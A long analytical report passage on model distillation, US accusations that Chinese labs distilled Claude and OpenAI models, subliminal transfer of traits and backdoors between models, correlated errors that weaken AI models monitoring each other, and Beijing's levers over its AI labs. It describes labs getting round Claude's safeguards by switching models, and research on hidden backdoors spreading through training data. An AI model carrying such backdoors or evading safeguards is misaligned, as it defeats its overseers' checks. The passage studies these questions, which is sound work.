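
Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Unlike shares, loans and leases, which need the other side's consent, a lab can distil a competitor's model even if the competitor forbids it. American companies and officials say that most of China's best-known labs have done so. If they are right, some frontier developers owe part of their position to other frontier developers.

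### How distillation works

The model that supplies the answers is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. The process has four steps:

1. The lab collects prompts of the kind it wants the student to handle well.
2. The teacher answers them.
3. The lab throws out bad answers, such as computer code that fails its tests.
4. The lab adjusts the student's weights so that the student becomes more likely to give the teacher's answers.

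A language model writes in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how far the student is from the teacher. If the lab has only the teacher's written answer, the loss for one prompt is

L = −Σₜ ln q(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the answer's token number t, and q is the probability that the student gives to that token after seeing the prompt and the tokens before it. If the lab also has the probability p that the teacher gave to each possible token v, it can use

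L = −Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ln q(v | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia. The teacher wrongly gives Sydney a probability of 80 per cent and Canberra 20 per cent, and when asked once, it writes "Sydney". The student starts out better informed, with only 40 per cent on Sydney. Treating each city as one token, the losses are:

| Student's probability for Sydney | Loss using the written answer | Loss using the teacher's probabilities |
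|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.93 |

If the student trains on the teacher's written answer, the loss keeps falling as the student becomes more confident in the wrong answer, Sydney. If it trains on the teacher's probabilities, the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly. Neither formula includes the true answer, so in both cases a student that would probably have answered correctly before training will probably answer incorrectly afterward.

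Companies that sell access to closed models generally return text without the full list of token probabilities, so a lab that distils a rival's model usually has to rely on written answers. It can also have the rival's model grade its own model's attempts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, and labs also use a rival's model to generate practice tasks. A model trained on its own graded attempts could in principle become more capable than the rival's.

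### What the student gets

A model trained on another model's outputs easily picks up its style. Gudibande and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of the imitating models' replies to be at least as good as ChatGPT's, but the models improved little on tests of knowledge.

A teacher model can also pass on reasoning ability if it writes out its steps and the student is already capable. In 2025, DeepSeek trained a mid-sized Qwen model from Alibaba on worked solutions from DeepSeek's own R1 model, and the student scored 72.6 per cent on a mathematics competition. The same Qwen model scored 47.0 per cent when DeepSeek instead trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and is rewarded for correct answers.

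A lab that trains on a rival's outputs doesn't get the rival's data centres, its original training data or the researchers who know how to build its next model. The lab's model probably doesn't get the safeguards of the rival's model either, since a lab collecting useful answers has little reason to train on refusals.

A lab that trains on a rival's outputs still has to do the earlier stages of training itself, because it can't collect enough outputs to replace them. DeepSeek trained V3, the model R1 was built on, on 14.8 trillion tokens. In February 2026 Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese labs. If each exchange yielded 2,000 tokens of usable text, the total would be 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2 per cent of V3's training data. But DeepSeek had used only about 800,000 examples to pass on R1's reasoning to other models, so 16 million exchanges could make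 a large difference at the last stage of training.

### The accusations

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek. It did not publish the evidence. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested its models' outputs, according to Just Security.

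Anthropic published its first account the same month, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Its second, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), appeared in September and covered seven labs. The figures in both are minimums:

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude, February account | Exchanges with Claude, September account | Average per day, September account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Not named | 151 million, May to July | 1.6 million |
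| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (GLM) | Not named | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | Not named | 400,000, 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | – |
| SenseTime | Not named | No figure | – |

An earlier letter from Anthropic to American lawmakers, described by Lawfare, had put Alibaba's total at 28.8 million between 22 April and 5 June.

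On 30 September, OpenAI also accused people working for Moonshot of being behind a "core cluster" of a July campaign to extract its models' reasoning. OpenAI said the campaign involved 15,000 suspicious users by the time it stopped them. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for blaming Moonshot.

The US government has gone further than the companies. In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said such campaigns let foreign labs release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The State Department then cabled American diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar. In September the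 NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, issued an advisory with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The agencies named six companies and, as quoted by CyberScoop, called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese labs' development strategy.

### The replies

DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, in material published with its *Nature* paper on R1. It said V3's training data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, and it had not deliberately included text from OpenAI's models. But it conceded that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly. If so, the same is true to some degree of every model trained on recent web pages.

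R1's reasoning came mainly from reinforcement learning, according to the paper. An experimental version that learned without worked solutions raised its score on the same mathematics competition from 15.6 per cent to more than 70 per cent. This is good evidence that DeepSeek could produce strong reasoning by its own methods. It doesn't rule out some use of OpenAI's outputs elsewhere, and it isn't evidence for or against claims about DeepSeek's conduct in 2026.

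The other labs have said less. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three labs accused in February had responded at publication. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported the accusation against it in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of the research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months later. Tian said distillation was common across the industry and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder".

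China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July 2026, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 15 July. In the most specific rebuttal, Moonshot employee Randy Xian said sarcastically that the company must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also reported AI experts' objections that the government had not justified its claim and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

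Xian was right that 15 days is too short to train a model like K3 from scratch. A short final stage of training might fit in that time, and Anthropic said that MiniMax once redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. But Anthropic's September report does little to support the White House's claim. It describes campaigns against the older Opus models and says that only one distillation case, apparently Zhipu's, involved Fable or the more powerful Mythos models. Moonshot may well have learned from Claude, but probably from models released before Fable.

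Anthropic's reports are the most detailed evidence, though outsiders can't check the records behind them. Anthropic also competes with the accused labs and has long supported limits on selling chips to China. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) offers some independent support. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents, including papers, patents and company disclosures, and found that Chinese organisations were using American models' outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways to train domestic rivals.

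Several of these labs therefore very likely distilled American models on a large scale. It is unknown how much of their ability came from distillation, because a count of exchanges doesn't show how many were used in training or how much they helped. The published figures also can't establish the advisory's claim that distillation is the core of the labs' strategy.

### If the teacher cuts off access

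A lab that trains on a rival's outputs depends on that rival much less than OpenAI depended on Microsoft in 2023. OpenAI would have stopped training and serving models if Microsoft had switched off its machines. The distilling lab has its own weights and computers, so if the rival disappeared it could go on serving its customers and would lose only a source of future improvements.

Distillation also gives the teacher little say over the student's decisions. In the invented case of Alder and Birch, Alder could threaten to cancel Birch's lease because both sides acknowledged it. A teacher can hardly bargain by threatening to cut off a student it is already trying to ban.

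It is harder to tell whether the student could stay near the frontier alone. Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, according to an estimate cited by Just Security. Epoch AI found the same average, with the gap varying between four and 14 months. A seven-month gap would put the typical leading Chinese model just outside the frontier if the definition allowed a lag of up to six months.

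Other measures show a smaller gap. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* looked at a leaderboard where users vote between two chatbots' answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported Anthropic's warning that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos in hacking ability. Anthropic had announced the first Mythos model in April 2026, so the gap in hacking may have been less than six months.

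But the size of the gap doesn't reveal how much a lab depends on its teachers. Suppose a lab is L months behind and would progress alone at a fraction r of the leaders' speed. If it loses all its teachers, then after m months it will be

L + (1 − r)m

months behind. A lab that starts seven months behind and can keep up unaided (r = 1) will still be seven months behind a year later. If it can manage only half the leaders' speed, it will be 13 months behind, and if it can't progress at all, 19. All three labs would look the same on the day they lost access.

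Nobody has measured r, but there is some evidence about it. In 2025 Moonshot published a method for keeping an efficient training technique stable in a trillion-parameter model, and used it to build Kimi K2. A lab that only copied answers couldn't have produced that method or DeepSeek's work on R1. Zhipu also apparently came close to Mythos in hacking without access to it, since the Mythos models are not open to the public and Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil them.

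Zhipu had other teachers, though. Anthropic reported that Zhipu first tried to learn hacking skills from Fable, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American lab's leading model. A single company can't cut off a lab that has several teachers. Doing so would take all the leading developers, either acting together or separately deciding to keep their best models private.

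Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reported that Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner ByteDance, had barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. Anthropic's list of seven labs doesn't include ByteDance. So at least one large Chinese developer thought it could do without distillation, but ByteDance is only partly comparable to Moonshot or Zhipu because it is far richer.

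A better test may already be under way. In October 2026, according to EconoTimes, Anthropic said early results showed that new safeguards had cut the data distillers got from Claude by 90 to 99 per cent. If other American labs achieve similar cuts, the accused labs' next few models should show how much those labs had relied on distillation. A widening gap between their models and the American ones would suggest dependence, though tighter limits on chip sales could also widen it.

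Anthropic's September report also describes a more direct kind of dependence, in which Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. According to the report, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests over ten days. If this is true, customers who used Moonshot's Kimi to check Claude's work may sometimes have received another answer from Claude.

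### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can copy its teacher's visible mistakes, as with Sydney, and may also pick up traits that no one can see in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a second copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards.

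They repeated the experiment with a teacher trained to behave badly, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful or hostile answers to nearly 10 per cent of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of a normal teacher.

The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. When both come from the same model, they start with identical weights, so training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers also moves its other weights towards the teacher's, including those behind the preference for owls. Training a different model on the same numbers doesn't move its weights in that direction.

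*Beyond Owls* (2026) found that skills can pass in this way too. The teacher model could count letters with 97.6 per cent accuracy. A student built on the same base model improved at this task by 16.8 percentage points after training on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated prompts, and a variant of the method raised the gain to 32.5 points. A student from a different model family scored 9.5 per cent, about the same as before. The paper also reports that backdoors, meaning hidden behaviours that a trigger switches on, can spread this way.

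Checking a student model for its teacher's known quirks may not be enough. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that one trait in the teacher can strengthen a different trait in the student, and that tests for the same trait in both can miss this.

Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adding a small set of new weights to a model and leaving the original ones unchanged. *Beyond Owls* used LoRA in at least some of its experiments, so it doesn't settle the question. If the effect does depend on LoRA, it may not appear when a lab updates all of a model's weights.

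Claude and Kimi have different base models, so on this evidence hidden traits should not pass between them. The danger is greater when two companies build on the same base model, as would happen if Microsoft started from OpenAI's weights.

### Similar mistakes without distillation

Even models with no known connection to each other make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if the models had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent.

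They then estimated what made a pair more alike:

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both are wrong, for an average pair from different companies | 40% | 60% |
| Added if the same company made both | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added if both have the same base architecture | 7.6 points | Not measured |
| Added if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

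Shared origins mattered more on Hugging Face, where all the models are open and many are variants of one another. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, which includes many closed commercial models and so is closer to the frontier.

Faulty questions may account for part of the accuracy effect. The Helm data come from a test called MMLU, and *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema and colleagues, 2024) estimated that about 6.5 per cent of its questions contain errors. If the official answer is wrong, two good models that both give the right answer will appear to share a mistake. This matters most for the best models because they make few real mistakes.

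Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for models agreeing simply because both are usually right:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. If two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly, they would be expected to both be right 64 per cent of the time and to choose the same wrong answer 1.3 per cent of the time, so their expected agreement is 65.3 per cent. If they actually agree on 80 per cent of the questions, κ is about 0.42. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum. The full version of κ uses the models' probabilities for each option instead of a single choice.

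Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group that came from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Because the comparison left out pairs from the same developer, a company's copies of its own models can't explain the result, but the comparison could still include models that one company had distilled from another's.

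Another part of the study by Kim and colleagues gives stronger evidence that models can behave alike without distillation. They had 20 models from Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI rate how well job applicants' résumés fitted various jobs, and compared the ratings with human ones. The models tended to depart from the human ratings in the same direction, with an average correlation of about 0.65 between pairs. Coming from the same company added only 0.02, too little to distinguish from chance. None of these five companies is accused in the American complaints about distillation. Their models probably rate alike largely because the companies train on much of the same web text and use similar methods to make their models helpful, though some of the shared departures may reflect the human raters' quirks.

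Comparing models' mistakes can also suggest connections that nobody has announced. A Google model and one from Writer, a smaller American company, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the Helm questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

Shared mistakes weaken Forethought's proposal that developers' systems should monitor each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. A large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a large Meta model 67 per cent of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Meta model was right 51 per cent of the time and the small Qwen model 41 per cent.

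Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews its favourite quarter of applicants. If 20 employers had unrelated preferences, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer instead used a randomly chosen AI model to rank applicants, about 20 per cent got none, roughly the same as with five or six employers with unrelated preferences. Some employers used the same model, and some applicants may have been unsuitable, so shared mistakes don't explain the whole difference. But an applicant whom one model underrated was much less likely to get an interview elsewhere than if the 20 employers' preferences had been unrelated.

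## Chinese labs under party and state direction

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and ByteDance build competing models and take customers from one another, but they answer to the same government and ruling party. State direction is the ability of a government or ruling party to decide what a developer does, beyond setting general rules that apply to all. If Beijing can direct all six labs, they may count as one decision-maker rather than six.

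The European Commission, which enforces EU merger law, faced much the same problem when Chinese state-owned companies began buying European businesses. Angela Zhang's *The Single-Entity Theory* (2012) examines five early cases. In each, the Commission asked whether the buyer acted independently of the Chinese state or whether the state could coordinate it with other state-owned companies in the same industry.

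### How the Commission counted China's energy companies

The Commission could leave the question open in the early cases because the answer didn't affect the outcome. That changed in 2016, as the Chinese law firm Global Law Office (2020) explains, because of a deal in which CGN, a Chinese nuclear company, had agreed to invest with the French electricity company EDF in three planned nuclear power stations in Britain. CGN's European turnover was below the €250 million threshold for EU merger review, so the Commission could examine the deal only if it added the turnover of other Chinese state-owned companies.

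Under the test in the European Commission's *Case M.7850* (2016), two state-owned companies count separately if each has an independent power of decision. The Commission asks whether each company decides its own strategy, business plan and budget, and whether the state could order the companies to coordinate their commercial conduct or make it easier for them to do so.

Central SASAC, the body that holds the Chinese central government's shares in large companies, owned 90 per cent of CGN, and the government of Guangdong province owned the rest. CGN and EDF still argued that CGN was independent. Under a 2008 Chinese law, the government must not intervene in state-owned companies' legitimate business. SASAC had chosen seven of CGN's nine directors, but the two companies said it could remove them only for misconduct or breaking the rules. No CGN director also served at SASAC, and CGN had a policy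 against sharing confidential information with other state-owned companies.

The Commission thought the 2008 law's promise of non-intervention was too broad to outweigh the powers that the same law and other rules gave SASAC. SASAC appointed senior managers, assessed them every year and decided their rewards and punishments. Companies had to send it their annual investment plans and report any project they added later. SASAC could therefore influence CGN's strategy without sharing directors with it.

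As evidence of coordination, the Commission pointed to an alliance that CGN, its rival CNNC and other nuclear companies had formed in 2014. According to the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, the government had directed them to form it to "eliminate detrimental or unseemly competition in export markets". CGN and CNNC had also agreed to market a reactor design jointly. The Commission concluded that it should add up the turnover of all the energy companies under Central SASAC. The turnover of one of them, the chemicals group ChemChina, was enough to pass the threshold. The Commission then cleared the deal.

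The Commission considered it enough that SASAC could interfere with strategic investments and coordinate the companies. The published decision cites no occasion on which SASAC overruled CGN's managers. The Commission's group covered only one industry and one owner, and it left open whether companies owned by provincial governments belonged in it.

Critics have attacked the ruling from opposite sides. Zhang (2018), in *The Antitrust Paradox of China, Inc*, argues that it contradicts the Commission's treatment of Europe's own state-owned companies, and that EU merger law is poorly suited to addressing the harm state ownership can do to competition. *Invisible Hand*, a study of the same cases, also finds them inconsistent, but argues that the Commission should treat Chinese state companies as one entity more systematically. Zhang's earlier article warned that this single-entity theory works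 as "both a shield and a sword". It brings more deals within the Commission's reach, but it also lets a merger between two state companies escape review if they already count as one entity.

### From state companies to private labs

Most of the Commission's reasoning depends on SASAC's role at CGN, and SASAC has no such role at the six labs. It doesn't appoint Moonshot's managers, set their pay or receive ByteDance's investment plans. Founders or ordinary shareholders control the labs, which look far more independent on strategy and budgets than CGN did.

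The Commission's concern with coordination could also apply to private companies, because a government can coordinate them through licences, subsidies or threats. *Beyond Ownership* (Milhaupt and Zheng, 2015) argues that the Chinese state has less control over state-owned companies, and more over private ones, than its shareholdings suggest. Large, successful Chinese companies of both kinds tend to dominate their markets, receive subsidies, stay close to officials and carry out state policy, so private ownership is weak evidence that a lab is free of state direction.

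Milhaupt and Zheng's argument also counts against treating the labs as branches of the state. They explain Chinese state capitalism mainly by "capture of the state", in which companies use their closeness to officials to obtain favours. If they are right, influence runs in both directions, and a lab that carries out state policy may have helped to write it. They published before any of the AI startups among the six existed, so their account needs checking against what Beijing has since done to AI companies.

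Beijing has at least nine ways of influencing the labs:

| Channel | What it lets the party or state do | Known use on the six labs or their owners |
|---|---|---|
| Party committees | Press party policy from inside a company | Committees at Alibaba and ByteDance, with no known order about a model |
| Small state shareholdings | Appoint a director and influence content | Subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba |
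| 2017 intelligence law | Demand help in secret | None public |
| Registration and content rules | Keep a chatbot off the Chinese market | Routine for all six |
| State funds and compute | Own shares, and offer or withhold money and machines | Investments in Zhipu and DeepSeek, with no known instructions |
| Guidance on chips | Steer what labs buy | ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek in 2025 |
| Travel approval | Keep researchers in China | Alibaba and DeepSeek in 2026 |
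| Foreign investment review | Cancel a sale | Manus in 2026, but none of the six |
| Export controls | Restrict what technology a lab sends abroad | DeepSeek and MiniMax registered in October 2026 |

### Party committees, small stakes and the intelligence law

The Communist Party's constitution calls for a party branch in any workplace with three or more party members, and China's Company Law requires companies to provide the "necessary conditions" for the branch's activities. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses and decides major matters. In a private company, its formal task is to guide the company in following the law and party policy, and it has no legal right to overrule the board.

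ByteDance's history suggests how a party committee may still matter. In April 2018 the broadcasting regulator ordered the company to close a popular joke app. The next day the founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised publicly and promised to strengthen the party's work inside ByteDance and increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. Although the order came from a regulator, ByteDance made amends partly by building up the party's presence.

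Small state shareholdings, often called golden shares, give the state a formal position in a company for very little money. In 2021 a company backed by state bodies, including a fund tied to the internet regulator, bought 1 per cent of a ByteDance subsidiary that holds licences for its Chinese apps. It gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. A state investor took a similar stake in an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023. A stake that small would rarely give an investor material influence by itself, but a company is likely to listen to an investor connected to its regulator, however few votes that investor holds. Neither stake is known to have affected a frontier model.

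The National Intelligence Law of 2017 is broader. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. They could presumably ask a lab for its users' conversations, a copy of its weights or a model adapted for spying. No such request to any of the six labs is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that none has been made, because Article 7 also requires secrecy from those who help. Since the law concerns intelligence work, it would be an odd way to dictate a lab's prices or which model it trains next.

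### Approval before launch

Since August 2023, interim measures have required generative AI services offered to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values" and have banned them from producing content that, for example, incites people to overthrow the state. If a service could shape public opinion, as any popular chatbot could, the company that offers it must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

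A technical standard published in 2024 requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, a set of questions that the model should refuse, and another set that it should answer. In a random sample of the model's answers to the test bank, at least 90 per cent must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer, so a developer can't pass by making a chatbot that refuses everything political.

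These rules apply to every company, so they aren't state direction in themselves. The regulator's discretion over each application is closer to state direction, because a lab waiting for approval has a reason to please the regulator. But the measures exempt research and products not offered to the Chinese public, so a lab can train a model and sell it abroad without this approval.

The content rules do more to make the labs' models fail in the same way. If a researcher asks Qwen about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 and checks the answer with Kimi, both may refuse or repeat the official position, even though neither lab copied the other. On questions the party cares about, the same answer from six Chinese chatbots may be little more evidence than an answer from one.

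### State money and the choice of chips

Several governments have invested in Chinese labs. In March 2025 Zhipu raised money from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu, each of which hoped to attract AI business to its own city. The Commission never decided whether to treat local and central state owners as a single owner. In AI there is some reason to treat them separately, since a city government that has invested in a lab wants it to outperform a neighboring city's lab.

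Central state companies have now bought into DeepSeek as well. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, first financed it from his hedge fund, and a funding round in June 2026 secured his control, according to Jiang (2026) in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. A much larger round followed in October. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions had joined it.

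State-controlled investors bought small stakes in DeepSeek, according to company records published in November and described in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). The new investors hold their shares through a partnership that owns 17.3 per cent of the company. Two state-controlled investors, the telecoms company China Mobile and an entity under Citic Securities, each contributed about 7.7 per cent of the partnership's money, which gives each an indirect interest of about 1.3 per cent in DeepSeek (0.077 × 0.173). China Telecom holds less. Tencent, a private company with its own models, contributed more than any of them.

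Central SASAC, the body at the centre of the Commission's decision, owned most of CGN. It also controls China Mobile and China Telecom, through which it now has a small indirect interest in DeepSeek. That interest falls far short of the power to appoint DeepSeek's managers, but it may give officials more insight into the company and easier access to Liang.

Beijing has interfered more directly with the chips that labs buy. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. That September the regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to the Financial Times. One official body thus influenced the choice of chips, one of a lab's most important decisions, at several competitors at once. This is the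 closest parallel in AI to the coordination that the Commission found among nuclear companies.

Official guidance can influence a lab's decisions even when it doesn't achieve its aim. The Financial Times had reported a month earlier that officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from Huawei, a Chinese company. DeepSeek tried, ran into persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia chips for training, which delayed the model by months.

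Local governments also use subsidies. Some provinces have cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that use Chinese chips. Data centres with foreign chips don't qualify. Labs can still choose foreign chips, but the subsidy lowers the cost of running Chinese ones.

Beijing's leverage over the labs will grow if chips remain scarce. Tencent said in November 2026 that its next model would be late, and Alibaba expected its cloud business to grow more slowly for a year. In EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), the analyst Wei Sun blamed American export controls. If Beijing began allocating the scarce chips among labs, it would have the kind of power over all of them at once that Microsoft had over OpenAI in 2023.

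### Limits on travel

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval before travelling abroad. By late September the authorities had told some founders and executives that their spouses and children needed approval too, even for a short holiday. 吳 (2026), in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, relays the report and notes that the approval requirement is not a complete travel ban. Bloomberg's sources expected the list of people who need approval to grow.

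New entry and exit rules give the Chinese authorities an explicit legal basis for stopping engineers, founders and specialists from leaving the country (Prior, 2026, *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*). The rules took effect on 15 September 2026 and cover people whose departure might endanger the security of China's industry or technology.

These rules partly protect a lab, since an American company would now struggle to hire away DeepSeek's team as Microsoft did Inflection's. But they also give officials power over the people who run the lab. A founder whose family needs the government's permission to travel has one more reason not to quarrel with it, regardless of who owns the lab's shares.

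The travel rules keep talent in China, but they don't distribute it among the labs or stop a researcher from moving from DeepSeek to ByteDance.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus, a startup with Chinese founders, makes an AI agent that can write software or do market research. It builds on models from other companies, so it isn't a frontier developer. The company moved to Singapore in June 2025, and Meta bought it that December for about $2 billion.

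On 27 April 2026 China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and ordered everyone involved to withdraw. ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* reported that the agency announced this in a one-line statement. According to the law firm O'Melveny, the order referred to the Manus "project" rather than a legal entity, as if to reach the Chinese business behind the Singapore company. In *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), a Beijing lawyer calls the decision probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in Chinese AI under security review rules from 2021. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta's Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* reports that the authorities had never publicly used this kind of review before and chose it over antitrust law and export controls.

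The NDRC had little formal power over an American buyer and a company in Singapore, but it could press them in other ways. The Online Citizen's *China blocks Meta’s US$2B Manus acquisition amid intensifying AI rivalry* (2026) reports that Manus executives faced limits on leaving China during the review. Meta gave way, and in August Manus announced that it would operate independently again, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026). By October Manus had raised $500 million, according to Peng's *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (2026).

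In this case state direction kept apart two companies that would otherwise have merged. That left one more separate company than the merger would have, though Manus's founders had lost the freedom to sell. The order also affected labs that had never tried to sell themselves. The security review rules had existed for five years without a known AI case, but after April no Chinese founder could assume that moving abroad would exempt a company from them.

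### Control over what leaves the country

In the weeks before July 2026, officials from the commerce ministry and the NDRC met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai). *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says they discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased and open-weight ones, and raised the possibility of restricting who may invest in AI startups. A panel of Chinese legal experts had earlier suggested three tiers: a simple filing for basic open-source tools, a security review for stronger ones, and a ban on public release, or on use outside China, for the most sensitive frontier models.

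The proposal the government published on 16 October was milder. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned or restricted exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of large models trained on key sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information systems. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) adds that it would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities.

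Under China's proposed AI export controls, foreign customers could still use Chinese models through APIs, websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would apply when a lab deploys a restricted model on servers abroad or transfers the technology itself. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, according to *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) from Xinhua, the state news agency.

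The consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, but labs have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft was published. *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) quotes an account affiliated with state television as saying that by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. Both companies had already been releasing models worldwide for years without seeking permission.

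A duty to register is much weaker than an order not to release. Zhipu put the weights of GLM-5.3 online at about the time the draft appeared, despite Anthropic's warning about the model's hacking ability. But Beijing now learns of some releases in advance, and it could refuse a licence if a final list takes effect. Several of these labs have relied heavily on open weights to win users abroad. If Beijing barred them from releasing the weights of their best models, they would all have to change strategy at the same time.

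### The case for counting six

The labs usually behave like rivals. In May 2024 three of them undercut one another on price, which a common owner would have had no commercial reason to do. DeepSeek released a model that cost one yuan, about 14 US cents, per million tokens of input. Nine days later ByteDance launched one at 0.8 yuan, and the following week Alibaba cut the price of one of its Qwen models from 20 yuan to 0.5.

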